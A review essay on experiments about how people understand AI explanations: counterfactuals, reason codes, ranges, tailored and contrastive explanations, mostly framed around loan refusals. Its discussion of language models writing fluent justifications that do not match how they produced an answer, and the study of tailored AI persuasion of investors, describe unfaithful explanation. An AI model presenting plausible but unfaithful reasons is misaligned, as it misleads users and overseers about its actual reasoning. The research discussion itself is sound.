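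Participants played a game in which they had to find a healthy diet for an alien called a Shub. They could combine up to six leaves from each of five plants, and every leaf used up part of a time budget. A hidden rule made three of the plants matter. Participants chose how many leaves of each plant the program could use. If their diet failed, they could press a help button to get a counterfactual suggestion from UFCE or DiCE. A control group had no help button. Each of the three rounds was worth five points.

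The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants, with 24 in the control group, 20 using UFCE and 26 using DiCE. Both groups with explanations scored higher than the control group, and UFCE users scored higher than DiCE users (p = 0.022). People with explanations were also better at saying which plants mattered, but UFCE had no advantage over DiCE on this. The three groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the system's predictions.

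UFCE users did report more confidence in the suggestions than DiCE users, and felt safer relying on them. Their answers were significantly more favourable on four of the 16 survey questions, including these two. The many comparisons and small groups call for some caution.

Both programs took the same kind of input from users, so comparing them doesn't test user feedback, though the title suggests it does. UFCE's higher scores may come from the way it searches. The control group got no suggestions at all, so comparing with it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either. A test of feedback would need a group that received suggestions ignoring the limits its members had set.

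### Reasons tailored by a language model

Language models make tailoring much easier because they can rewrite the same material for every reader, but adding their text doesn't necessarily help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Those who saw a language model's analysis alongside the AI's advice did not differ significantly in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance from those who saw only the advice. The analyses were not tailored to the reader.

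The 114 university students in Swamy and colleagues' study preferred theory-based explanations to the output of standard explanation tools 89.52% of the time. But the language model that selected the reasons also rewrote them as short, practical feedback with suggestions for what to do next. The students may have liked the advice or the clearer writing more than the choice of reasons.

Another option is to adapt explanations both to what people like and to how well they perform with them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) uses this approach to choose the type of explanation. Participants preferred explanations in words to the other types and also made fewer mistakes with them.

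The clearest evidence that tailored reasons can change decisions comes from an experiment with 240 American investors. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked them to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an AI (GPT-5.4) and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance by rotating through all six possible orders, so its recommendation didn't depend on the participant or on any judgement about the companies.

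For half the participants, the AI linked its arguments to their circumstances and values. It might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something that lasts than "chase a quick flip". The other half got the same recommendation and the same kind of evidence without these links. Separately, the researchers varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality.

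When the arguments were tailored, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when they weren't. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the tone had no reliable effect. People who got tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more. They didn't rate it as significantly more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, so a designer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the effect on decisions.

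Several rankings were defensible, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring made decisions better or worse. But tailored arguments were equally available for all six rankings, so their persuasiveness can't have depended on the AI finding the best ranking.

### Fitting the explanation to a mistaken belief

Selecting reasons by relevance has a weakness: people can be wrong about what is relevant. Suppose Jane's loan officer is sure that age plays no part in the bank's decisions and has marked it as irrelevant in earlier cases. The program greys out age, and the officer sees that the AI turned Jane down because of her income and credit score. Both reasons are genuine, but age was also one of the AI's main reasons. Playing it down gives the officer another case that seems to confirm the mistaken belief.

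An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would believe it and act on it. Selecting reasons because they match the user's beliefs makes an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Ahn and colleagues hypothesise that people value an explanation more when its selected factors fit their prior beliefs, so explanations selected this way may get higher ratings even when they are no more faithful.

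People also tend to favour reasons they agree with even without a filter. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied 607 laypeople playing investment games and 153 property experts estimating apartment prices. Ordinary feature-based explanations from LIME and SHAP, not tailored to the individual's beliefs, changed what participants believed about the factors involved. But the changes showed confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. A filter that plays down unwelcome factors could well make the problem worse.

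Similarly, participants in a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gave more weight to an AI's advice when its estimate agreed with their own, even when both were wrong. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own researchers, when checking their AI's explanations before the study, thought highly of the ones that highlighted the words they would have picked themselves.

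The evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports results that its authors think should ease worries about AI systems that give confirmatory feedback. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Batista and Griffiths in which AI use may have increased confirmation bias. Neither study concerns explanations filtered by relevance, so both bear on the objection only indirectly.

Lai and colleagues showed that selecting reasons by people's beliefs can reduce overreliance when those beliefs are mostly right. Their participants were fluent English speakers who knew that the word "this" is not evidence of a film's quality. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may not appear when the people giving input know little about the task, and suggest asking experts instead. Asking experts would help with a lack of knowledge but not with a mistake that most experts share, because a majority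 vote would build the mistake into everyone's explanation.

Their results give less evidence about whether selection hides the AI's real reasons. Participants rated their understanding of the AI higher when the program greyed out some of the words the AI had used, but nobody tested whether they could say how it reached its verdicts. Even the critique-based filter made doubtful choices. The words it most often greyed out included "not" and "bad", which can both matter a great deal in a film review.

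Suffian and colleagues' game can't test the objection about mistaken beliefs, because they chose an alien's diet as the topic so that nobody would have mistaken beliefs about it. The investment experiment is more informative about hidden reasons. The AI presented its ranking as its own judgement, but the researchers had set it by rotation, and participants learned this only afterwards. The tailored arguments still changed people's decisions.

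This risk is greater when a language model explains its own output, because it can write a convincing justification that doesn't match how it produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong. A sceptical reader can still find a greyed-out word on the screen, but if a fluent paragraph leaves out Jane's age, the loan officer has no sign that anything is missing.

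## How much an explanation can leave out

Once a designer has a standard for choosing reasons, they must decide how many to include and how much detail to give about each. A shorter explanation takes less effort to read, but it may leave out a fact the reader needs.

Early studies had mixed results. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation. An explanation is less complete if it covers only part of the system, and less sound if it describes the system inaccurately, for example by substituting a simpler rule. Seventeen people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in both completeness and soundness, and the researchers scored how well each person understood the recommender. Three of the four highest scores came from people whose explanations were the most complete and the most sound.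 The researchers had expected medium levels of both to be the best compromise, but most people in that group scored near the bottom. People given sound but incomplete explanations did about as badly. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are weak evidence at best.

In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) found that fuller explanations led healthcare professionals to rely too much on a system that supports diagnosis. René Kizilcec reported in 2016 that too much information about how an algorithm works can lower people's trust in it. None of these studies tested people in Jane's position, who have to decide what to do after a refusal.

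### A suggestion the applicant can't use

The counterfactual explanation Jane received was that she would have got the loan with a job and a higher income. If she can't work because she looks after her husband, the explanation is still true, but she can't act on it. She might have got the loan by asking for less money, but the explanation leaves that out.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos give a similar example in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). A bank tells an applicant that an extra $10,000 of income would have been enough for approval. The bank doesn't know that childcare prevents the applicant from working more shifts. The applicant might have found it easier to use less of their credit limit, for example by paying for some purchases with a debit card.

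The problem arises because the program looks for the counterfactual with the smallest change as measured in the bank's data, while how hard a change is for each person depends on facts that aren't in the data. Users can set limits on the search, as the players of the alien diet game did, but this only helps with obstacles they can express as limits on the model's inputs. The bank could avoid the problem by publishing its whole decision rule, but banks resist this because they want to protect their methods and fear that applicants will game the system. In practice, then, they have to choose which part of the rule to reveal.

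### Three experiments on trying again

Upadhyay and colleagues tested several ways of making this choice. They recruited participants online to play career counsellors for fictional college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's CV listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. A formula that participants never saw gave each skill a different weight and determined who got the internship.

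Participants could pick up to four courses for each student over three semesters, and every course added one star to a skill. They had to get the student accepted on the next attempt, and in as few semesters as possible because the student was short of money and risked eviction. Faster successes earned a larger bonus.

The formula took no account of the course timetable or the student's rent. The researchers used the timetable to create a circumstance unknown to the AI:

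- With an aligned timetable, a student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters.
- With a misaligned timetable, those courses took three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. The most important skill also had no course in the first semester, so simply working down a list of important skills didn't produce the fastest plan either.

The first experiment compared a counterfactual with reason codes. The counterfactual was an example CV that would have succeeded, including its star ratings. The reason codes were a ranked list of the three most important skills, without numbers. Lenders use similar lists in credit scoring.

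The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, shown as a bar chart in which longer bars meant more important skills. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. In each experiment, every participant used both kinds of explanation.

| Comparison with reason codes | Students accepted | Semesters, aligned timetable | Semesters, misaligned timetable |
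|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.00 vs 2.08* | 2.90 vs 2.47* |
| Feature attributions (100 people) | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.62 vs 2.52* |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% vs 72.3%* | 2.00 vs 2.01 | 2.95 vs 2.36* |

The figure for reason codes comes second in each cell, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The semester averages cover only successful applications, so they can range from two (best) to three (worst).

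The counterfactual did not get more students accepted, although the researchers had expected it to because it states exactly what would be enough. With misaligned timetables, it also led to much slower plans (r = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as a large effect). Successful plans made with the counterfactual averaged 2.90 semesters, which means that roughly nine in ten took the full three, compared with about half for reason codes. Most participants given the counterfactual followed it closely. Those given reason codes more often mentioned time when describing how they chose, and many moved on to the second most important skill when courses in the first came too late.

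With aligned timetables, the counterfactual was faster than reason codes by 0.08 semesters (r = 0.38, a medium effect). When the timetable clashed with its suggestion, it was 0.43 semesters slower. Which explanation is faster overall therefore depends on how often the suggestion clashes with something the AI has no information about. Given these differences, reason codes are faster on average if clashes occur in more than about 16% of cases. Upadhyay and colleagues think clashes are the more realistic situation, though nobody has measured how common they are among real loan or job applicants.

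The bar chart showed everything in the ranked list, plus how much more important each skill was. It didn't get significantly more students accepted, and it made plans slightly slower when the timetable was misaligned (r = 0.27). One participant took two courses in astronomy because it was "almost double the importance of the others". The extra detail was accurate, but it seems to have led some people to favour the top skill over speed.

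Two counterfactuals got more students accepted than reason codes did (r = 0.51). The third experiment also included a timetable that suited one of the two suggestions but not the other. With that timetable, most people chose the faster suggestion, and their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. But when neither suggestion fitted, two counterfactuals produced the largest delay of the three experiments (r = 0.75). Some participants thought they had to follow one of the slow suggestions, although a faster route existed.

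Whether two counterfactuals are better than reason codes then depends on how much the delay matters. If acceptance rates with misaligned timetables were close to the overall rates, about 4% of students given two counterfactuals would have been accepted within two semesters, compared with about 46% of those given reason codes. A student facing eviction would therefore be better off with reason codes, while one who could wait would be better off with two counterfactuals, because more students given those eventually got the internship.

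About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the alternative to reason codes, even where it had led to slower plans.

The experiments are good evidence that a single suggestion can fail, but weak evidence of how often it does. Participants advised invented students and had only a few cents at stake, the formula was simple, and the researchers designed the misaligned timetables so that following the suggestion would be slow. The experiments also had no group without an explanation.

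A counterfactual and a list of reason codes are both short, so length can't account for the results. The counterfactual gives exact amounts but leaves out which skills matter most, while reason codes list those skills without the amounts. Someone who can't make the best change needs to know what else counts, and a single counterfactual doesn't include that.

### A point and a range

A counterfactual can also give people more options by replacing exact values with ranges. The earlier lender approves anyone with 55 points, counting one point per £1,000 of income and two per year without a missed payment. The applicant has an income of £30,000 and five such years, which gives 40 points.

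A point counterfactual describes one application that would have succeeded, such as one with an income of £48,000 and five clean years. A region counterfactual, or interval counterfactual, gives a range for every input, such as an income of £47,000 to £60,000 and four to eight clean years. If the method is strict, any application within all the ranges will succeed. The table shows what each explanation would let the applicant work out about four possible new applications.

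| New application | Points | From the point | From the ranges | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £47,000, five clean years | 57 | Uncertain | Approval | Approval |
| £52,000, four clean years | 60 | Uncertain | Approval | Approval |
| £45,500, five clean years | 55.5 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Approval |
| £40,000, five clean years | 50 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Refusal |

With the ranges, the applicant knows that £47,000 is enough and that their income could drop somewhat after a raise to £52,000 and still be enough. But an applicant outside the ranges could still be approved. The income range starts at £47,000 because it also has to work for someone with only four clean years. An applicant with five clean years needs only £45,000, and may wait longer than necessary to reapply if they treat £47,000 as the minimum.

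In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment comparing point explanations, which give single values, with region explanations, which give ranges. The 252 participants imagined that an algorithm had rejected their loan applications. The model considered the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the loan's amount and term. For one application, the point explanation gave an applicant income of $854 and the region explanation gave $412 to $1,013. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

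They then answered 12 questions, four of each kind:

- Which of these changes is most likely to get the application approved?
- Would the algorithm accept or reject this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a rejection?

| Measure | Point | Region | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
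| Perceived understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that the type of explanation accounts for, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors. By the usual standards, all three effects are large. Random guessing would get a little over four answers right, so people with point explanations did only slightly better than chance.

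Part of this gap comes from how the questions were designed. For the third kind, the researchers had moved one feature close to the end of its approved range, and only the region explanations showed that range. People with a point explanation could do little but guess, so those four questions tested whether participants had the information more than whether they understood it. But real applicants need the same information if their income might change before the bank reconsiders their application. Participants with region explanations also did better on the other two kinds of question.

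Participants' accounts of how they answered help explain the difference. Of the 125 people given point explanations, 45 judged applications by how close they seemed to the example, which is unreliable because a nearby application can fail while a more distant one succeeds. Of the 127 given regions, 59 checked whether the values fell within the ranges. Using the extra information didn't take significantly longer. Presentation affected speed more, and people shown number lines finished about two minutes sooner than people shown sentences.

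Another gap is that a range shows where the model's approvals lie without justifying them. Across both types, 69 participants were confused about why particular values would lead to approval, especially when the explanation suggested a lower income or a larger loan. One understood why the algorithm had rejected the loan but wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

A later experiment found weaker evidence for ranges. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed how a house would need to differ for the AI to value it €50,000 lower.

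In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction and its explanation before giving their own estimate. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The coefficient was −0.164, or about a sixth of a standard deviation on the study's transformed scale. For point counterfactuals it was −0.123 (p = 0.079). The experiment doesn't establish that intervals reduce errors more than points do. Röber and colleagues write that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals, but they also report no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation.

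In another 20 trials, participants guessed the AI's prediction before seeing it, and no group did significantly better than the others. Finally, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations (a coefficient of 3.99 in log-odds, p < 0.01), but only when participants could see all the features of the house. The researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether this extra reliance was justified.

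Differences between the tasks may explain why the two experiments disagree. The loan questions asked how far an application could change and still succeed, which is what a range shows. Estimating a house's price doesn't depend much on knowing what would have made the AI's valuation €50,000 lower. The house-price intervals were also less informative, because the researchers had fixed their width at 10% of each feature's scale. The case for ranges is therefore strongest for people who plan to change something and try again.

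### What people read into the gaps

A short explanation can also mislead people who assume that it answers a question it doesn't address. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of an AI's predictions about whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. There were four types:

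- a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the features
- a counterfactual, which might tell someone that the model would have put them at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30
- the full model, as a decision tree or an equation with its coefficients

For each type of explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the explanation, but the other concerned something it left out, so the right answer was "impossible to infer". For example, a statement shown after the counterfactual might be that its two features were the most important for that person. They may not be, because the search looks only for a small change that flips the prediction.

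Only 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't infer this from the counterfactual, though that was still significantly better than for any of the other three types. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions each participant received, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

People had less trouble with statements about what the explanations did contain. They judged these correctly 85% of the time for the plot, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the full model. They understood the plot and the importance chart best, but also most often missed what those two left out. For the importance chart and the full model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. Participants rated the counterfactual and the full model as harder to understand than the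 other two.

The comparison between explanation types is only approximate, because each type came with different statements and some may have been harder than others. Still, the result for the full model shows that people can misunderstand even a complete explanation of how a model works. Half the participants misjudged a statement that they could have checked against the model.

Jane could misread a counterfactual about her income in the same way and decide not to challenge the decision, even though she had lost almost as many points for her age as for her income.

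### When a short explanation is enough

A short explanation helps when the missing details wouldn't change what the reader does. If Jane's bank had refused her only because her application lacked a bank statement, telling her that would be enough, and a list of ten other factors would only distract her. Similarly, in Upadhyay and colleagues' aligned timetables, the suggested courses were as good a choice as any, and people who followed the counterfactual averaged 2.00 semesters, the best possible result.

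A short explanation is riskier when an applicant could succeed in several ways and only she knows which are open to her. She then needs to know which other factors counted and roughly how much change would be enough. A ranked list would show the other factors, and a range would show the change needed. The two might work well together, but none of these experiments combined them.

Designers can also let readers choose how much detail to see. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations of the data used to train an AI. People who could open the details step by step took in more information than people who saw summaries, but reported a similar cognitive load. Showing all the details at once didn't consistently help people criticise the data more than a summary did. But participants felt most comfortable with summaries, so some readers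 may never open the rest.

Readers also have to realise that something is missing before they look for it, and most of Xuan and colleagues' participants didn't. The researchers doubt that a note about an explanation's limits would be enough, since any explanation leaves out too much to list. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance. Jane would then see what could have changed the decision and how heavily the model generally relies on age. The chart wouldn't show whether her own age had counted against her. The researchers also haven't tested whether such pairs prevent misreadings.

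## Whether people prefer contrastive and selective explanations

Some experiments find that people prefer contrastive explanations, particularly when the AI's output surprises them. The best evidence for this preference comes from two studies by Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases using a series of questions about them, so a program can explain a prediction by listing the answers that led to it. Maruf and colleagues tested whether people liked this basic explanation better with a contrast added.

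### When the prediction is a surprise

The first study had 83 participants, most of them living in Australia. About half played the director of a childcare centre who had bought an AI to predict whether a child would get a priority place, go on the waiting list or be rejected. The others played a sales representative at a telecoms company whose AI predicted which customers would leave.

In one case the AI predicted a priority place for a child who already had good childcare. A basic explanation would be that children with this child's features almost always get priority. The data would lead someone to expect the waiting list, because 54% of children with good childcare go on it and only 11% get priority. The contrastive explanation started with those figures and then gave an exception the AI had learned, that children with good childcare almost always get priority if they have average health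 and their parents have challenging jobs.

The foil here is the outcome suggested by the statistics for a single factor. A program can compute it without asking the user, but it is only an estimate of what the user expects. The estimate was probably more accurate in this study than it would be in ordinary use, because participants saw the relevant statistics before making their own prediction.

Participants then compared the two explanations side by side. In the childcare task they preferred the contrastive one in 112 of 205 judgements and the basic one in 45. In the telecoms task the figures were 117 and 78 out of 252. In the remaining judgements they chose both or neither. The significance tests counted each person's five or six judgements separately, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks from the totals.

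Maruf and colleagues used four kinds of contrastive explanation, and people didn't like them equally:

| What the contrast addressed | Childcare: contrastive vs basic | Telecoms: contrastive vs basic |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was unlikely given one factor | 33 vs 12 | 46 vs 21 |
| One factor made a particular other outcome more likely | 33 vs 13 | 23 vs 6 |
| As above, and the AI had ignored that factor | 38 vs 14 | 34 vs 31 |
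| The prediction was likely, but the AI had ignored the factor that made it so | 8 vs 6 | 14 vs 20 |

Participants liked the contrastive explanation when it addressed a surprising outcome. When the outcome was likely and only the AI's way of reaching it was unusual, they liked the basic explanation about as much as the contrastive one, although the numbers in that row are small.

The researchers also looked at what each participant had predicted. In the telecoms task, people preferred the contrastive explanation only when they had predicted something else or hadn't been able to decide. In the childcare task, they preferred it either way, but by a wider margin when the outcome surprised them. Participants who had expected a different outcome rated the contrastive explanation 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the AI's reasoning, and the basic one 2.66. Those who had guessed correctly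 rated them 3.61 and 3.20. Surprise therefore lowered the rating of the basic explanation but not the contrastive one, presumably because a list of reasons doesn't address why someone expected another result.

In the childcare task, people who weren't surprised thought the contrastive version contained slightly more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information than the basic one (2.80 against 2.54). People who had expected something else rated both versions 2.57.

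The researchers picked the cases with the strongest potential conflict between the prediction and what someone might expect. Some potential conflict occurred in 78% of the childcare cases and all of the telecoms cases set aside for testing, but many of these conflicts would have been milder than the ones participants saw. The average preference in everyday use could well be smaller.

### The questions people choose to ask

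In Maruf and colleagues' second study, 89 participants, nearly all in North America, pretended to be three patients in turn. For each patient, an AI predicted a high or low risk of a coronary event and gave a basic explanation. Participants then received the goal of understanding the AI's reasoning, changing the prediction or keeping it. They picked at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers.

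This table shows how popular each question was for each goal, with 1 as the most popular:

| Question | To understand | To change | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes would give me the other prediction? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Why didn't I get the other prediction? | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| What changes would leave my prediction the same? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| What if I changed one factor? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Which factors does the AI use? | 5 | 3 | 3 |
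| Which factors does the AI not use? | 2 | 5 | 5 |

People were curious about the other outcome, even when their goal had nothing to do with reaching it. But they more readily asked how to get it than why they hadn't got it, although the "why" question is the contrastive one that Miller's review treats as central to everyday explanation. For one man in his fifties at high risk, the answer to the "why" question was that about 60% of men in his age group with borderline HDL cholesterol are at low risk, but his total cholesterol was high. The answer to the "how" question was that the prediction would change if he lowered his total cholesterol or brought his HDL cholesterol to the optimal level. Both answers identify his total cholesterol, and the "how" answer adds changing his HDL cholesterol as another option.

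Participants rated the "how" answer 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness in changing the prediction, compared with 5.12 for the basic explanation. They found all the answers about equally useful for understanding the AI's reasoning, rating the "why" answer 5.81 and the basic explanation 5.90. This counts somewhat against the idea that contrast is what makes an explanation understandable. People may ask about the other outcome because they want to reach it or are just curious, without finding the answer any clearer than a list of the AI's reasons.

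In this study, each goal always came with the same patient, so an apparent difference between goals could be a difference between patients. Participants also chose their questions from a fixed menu and asked more than the three compulsory ones in only 5% of cases, so it is unclear how many they would have asked if none had been required.

### Six explanations of the same decision

Maruf and colleagues' first study compared a basic explanation with the same explanation plus a contrast. Ahn and colleagues instead compared contrastive explanations with a complete one. They asked 698 participants to consider decisions in six scenarios and rank six types of explanation. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation first.

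In one scenario, an AI-based screening process refuses a man called Peter a loan. The explanations include a complete one, a counterfactual one, a comparison with other people and a comparison with his own past.

The ranking varied greatly between scenarios. For loan refusals, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with other people ranked highest. For a travel delay, a comparison with the person's own past did as well as the complete explanation. These results make some sense, because a refused applicant can try again and may suspect that the bank treated someone else more generously. A delayed traveller usually can't do much about the delay, but may well want to know why the same trip took less time before.

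*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) supports the loan result using a different method, conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways and researchers work out how much each difference matters. Counterfactual explanations were unpopular except after a negative outcome, such as a refused loan. Users were also willing to accept some complexity, which fits Ahn and colleagues' survey, where complete explanations did well overall.

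Both studies suggest that results from loan refusals don't carry over well to other decisions. Research on counterfactual explanations, including Wachter and colleagues' original proposal, often uses loan refusals as an example, but people like such explanations more than usual when a loan is refused. Someone whose loan the bank approved has little reason to care what would have led to a refusal, unless they worry about losing the loan later.

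Participants' comments help explain why contrast didn't do better. Some people disliked comparisons they hadn't wanted. Comparisons with other people are especially risky, since Peter might find it irrelevant or even insulting to be told that other applicants had better finances. Participants also commented on how familiar the factors in an explanation were. If people like an explanation partly because they recognise its factors, a selective explanation's rank depends on which factors the designer picked as well as how many.

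Ahn and colleagues also found that how much people valued the different explanations varied with their cognitive load and engagement. They used a path analysis, a set of connected regressions, to estimate how people's traits and their way of processing an explanation relate to their judgements of it. These associations can't establish that engagement caused someone to like an explanation, since liking an explanation may also lead a person to read it more carefully.

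In this analysis, the paper links the counterfactual explanation to "higher perceived ability", but the coefficients for ability are negative, which would normally mean the opposite. The wording or the table may contain a mistake, or the scale may run in an unexpected direction. Until this is resolved, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence that counterfactuals suit people who feel more able, or less able, to deal with explanations.

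The paper's discussion also conflicts with its results. It describes contrastive explanations as less effective in time-sensitive and win-or-lose situations. But in the loan refusal scenario, a clear case of losing, two of the explanations that involve a comparison ranked highest. In the travel delay scenario, which is time-sensitive, the comparison with the past did as well as the complete explanation. The results by scenario deserve more weight than the discussion's generalisation.

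The survey asked participants to rank explanations of imagined decisions. Someone who has actually been refused a loan and needs the money might care much more about what to change to get approved than participants who only imagined the refusal. The survey also had no condition without an explanation, so the ranking shows which of the six explanations people liked best but not whether they would have preferred none.

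### Contrast or length?

The contrastive explanations in Ahn and colleagues' survey were all short as well. When people ranked one of them below the complete explanation, they may have disliked the comparison, or they may have wanted to see more of the factors. Separating these possibilities takes explanations that vary the two things independently. For Jane's refused loan, they could look like this:

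| | One factor | All the factors |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Your income counted against you. | Your income, age, credit score and three other factors counted against you. |
| Comparison with others | Your income was lower than that of people who got this loan. | The same comparison for each of the six factors. |

If people preferred both explanations in the bottom row to the ones above them, the reason would be the contrast. If they preferred both explanations in the right-hand column to the ones on their left, the reason would be the amount of information. Testing a short contrastive explanation against a complete one is roughly the same as comparing only the bottom-left explanation with the top-right one, so it can't show which of these is the reason.

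Maruf and colleagues' first study had the reverse problem. Its contrastive explanations contained everything in the basic ones plus an extra part, and averaged 60 words against 29. So people preferred the longer explanations in both studies, although these were contrastive in this study and not in the other. Both results would make sense if people mostly wanted more information, but they look contradictory if contrast is what matters.

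Other evidence suggests that people often prefer fuller explanations. In Maruf and colleagues' second study, participants felt more need for further information after short answers (up to 39 words) than after long ones (50 words or more). *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations, which describe a change that would have left the outcome the same. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it would have refused the loan even if they had asked for less. A fuller version added a feature that this bare version left out. For each of 32 loan applications, participants picked the version they thought more useful to the customer. They chose the fuller one 80% of the time for refused loans and 69% for approved ones.

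This experiment had only 15 participants, so its 480 choices are weaker evidence than one choice each from 480 people would be. The participants were also judging what would help somebody else. But the two versions used the same kind of explanation and differed in how much they included, so the experiment tests the effect of the amount of information more cleanly than either of the larger studies.

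Length can't fully explain these preferences, though. The contrastive explanations in the last row of Maruf and colleagues' table were also longer than the basic ones, but people didn't clearly prefer them. For loan refusals, Ahn and colleagues' participants preferred short explanations to the complete one. It seems more likely that people want information that helps with their question, and that a longer explanation has a better chance of including it.

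### Preferring one explanation and trusting another

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff compared full explanations with contrastive ones that his program made by leaving out some of the factors. People might therefore prefer the contrastive explanations because they were shorter, but not because they contained more information.

Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

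| Action | Factors in the full explanation | What the contrastive explanation kept | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | The ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixes them by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| The drone flies towards a charging station | 4 | It isn't at the station yet | Full |
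| The drone hands over supplies | 7 | It is with the responder and has the supplies, which it hasn't yet delivered | None clear |
| The drone flies to the depot | 7 | It has no supplies and isn't at the depot | None clear |

In the depot scenario, opinion on the contrastive explanation was split, with many people on each side, even though the program had removed the most factors there. This suggests that people don't simply like short explanations.

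Winikoff suggests that people prefer the full explanation when the contrastive one answers a question they wouldn't have asked, as in his pancake example. The drone's flight to the charging station may be an even better illustration. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, and its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew towards the station instead of charging because it wasn't there yet. Hardly anybody would wonder about that. It is more natural to ask why the drone went off to charge instead of guiding the responder, and only the full explanation included the answer, which is that its battery was low.

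The full explanations had faults. The one for the cupboard said that the robot hadn't collected the ingredients, hadn't collected everything it needed and wanted to collect everything it needed. A good writer would have cut most of this without thinking about foils. In the last two scenarios, the full explanation mentioned a task of guiding the responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. So where people preferred the contrastive version, it may have been because the full one was clumsily written.

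The results for trust differed from those for preference. People who had received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). But neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above the level in the group with no explanation, whose medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Another passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but this doesn't affect the overall pattern.

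Without the group that received no explanation, the experiment would seem to show that contrastive explanations build trust. Comparison with that group suggests that full explanations may just as well have reduced trust. In two scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. These were also the only two scenarios where participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both kinds.

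People can prefer an explanation even when it makes them less confident in the system. Winikoff thinks that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. Another possible reason is that giving reasons invites people to look for problems with them. Someone who reads only that the drone flew to a charging station may assume it had to. Someone who also reads about the drone's low battery and other goals might wonder whether it should have helped the responder first. If so, lower confidence could mean the person has thought about the decision, and designers shouldn't automatically treat it as a failure.

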